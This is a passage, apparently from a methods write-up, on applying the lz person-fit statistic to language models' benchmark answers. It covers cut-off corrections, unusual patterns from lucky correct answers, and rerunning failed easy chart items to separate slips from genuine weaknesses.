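| One at 2, one at 1, one at −2 | −1.4 |
| One at 1, both at −2 | −3.9 |

The lz statistic flags the model that fails both of the easiest items, but on a test this short it doesn't flag a model for failing only one. Researchers also need to adjust the cut-off when they estimate ability from the same answers. As *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains, lz then no longer follows the standard normal distribution, and Snijders published a correction in 2001.

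A model can get a low person-fit value because it answered very hard items correctly, as well as because it failed easy ones. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied a person-fit statistic to language models' answers to medical questions. Weak models had unusual answer patterns more often than strong ones, mainly because they got some very hard questions right. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice chart questions could have the same effect.

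Person fit cannot replace repeated runs. If Model A's ten failures were on the hardest items, its pattern would look normal, although it would fail those items every time. A model that always misreads maps might get a low lz even though its answers never change. When a strong model fails easy chart items, researchers should check the extracted answers and then rerun those items. If the model now gets them right, the failures were probably slips. If it keeps failing, it has a specific weakness or the answer key is wrong.
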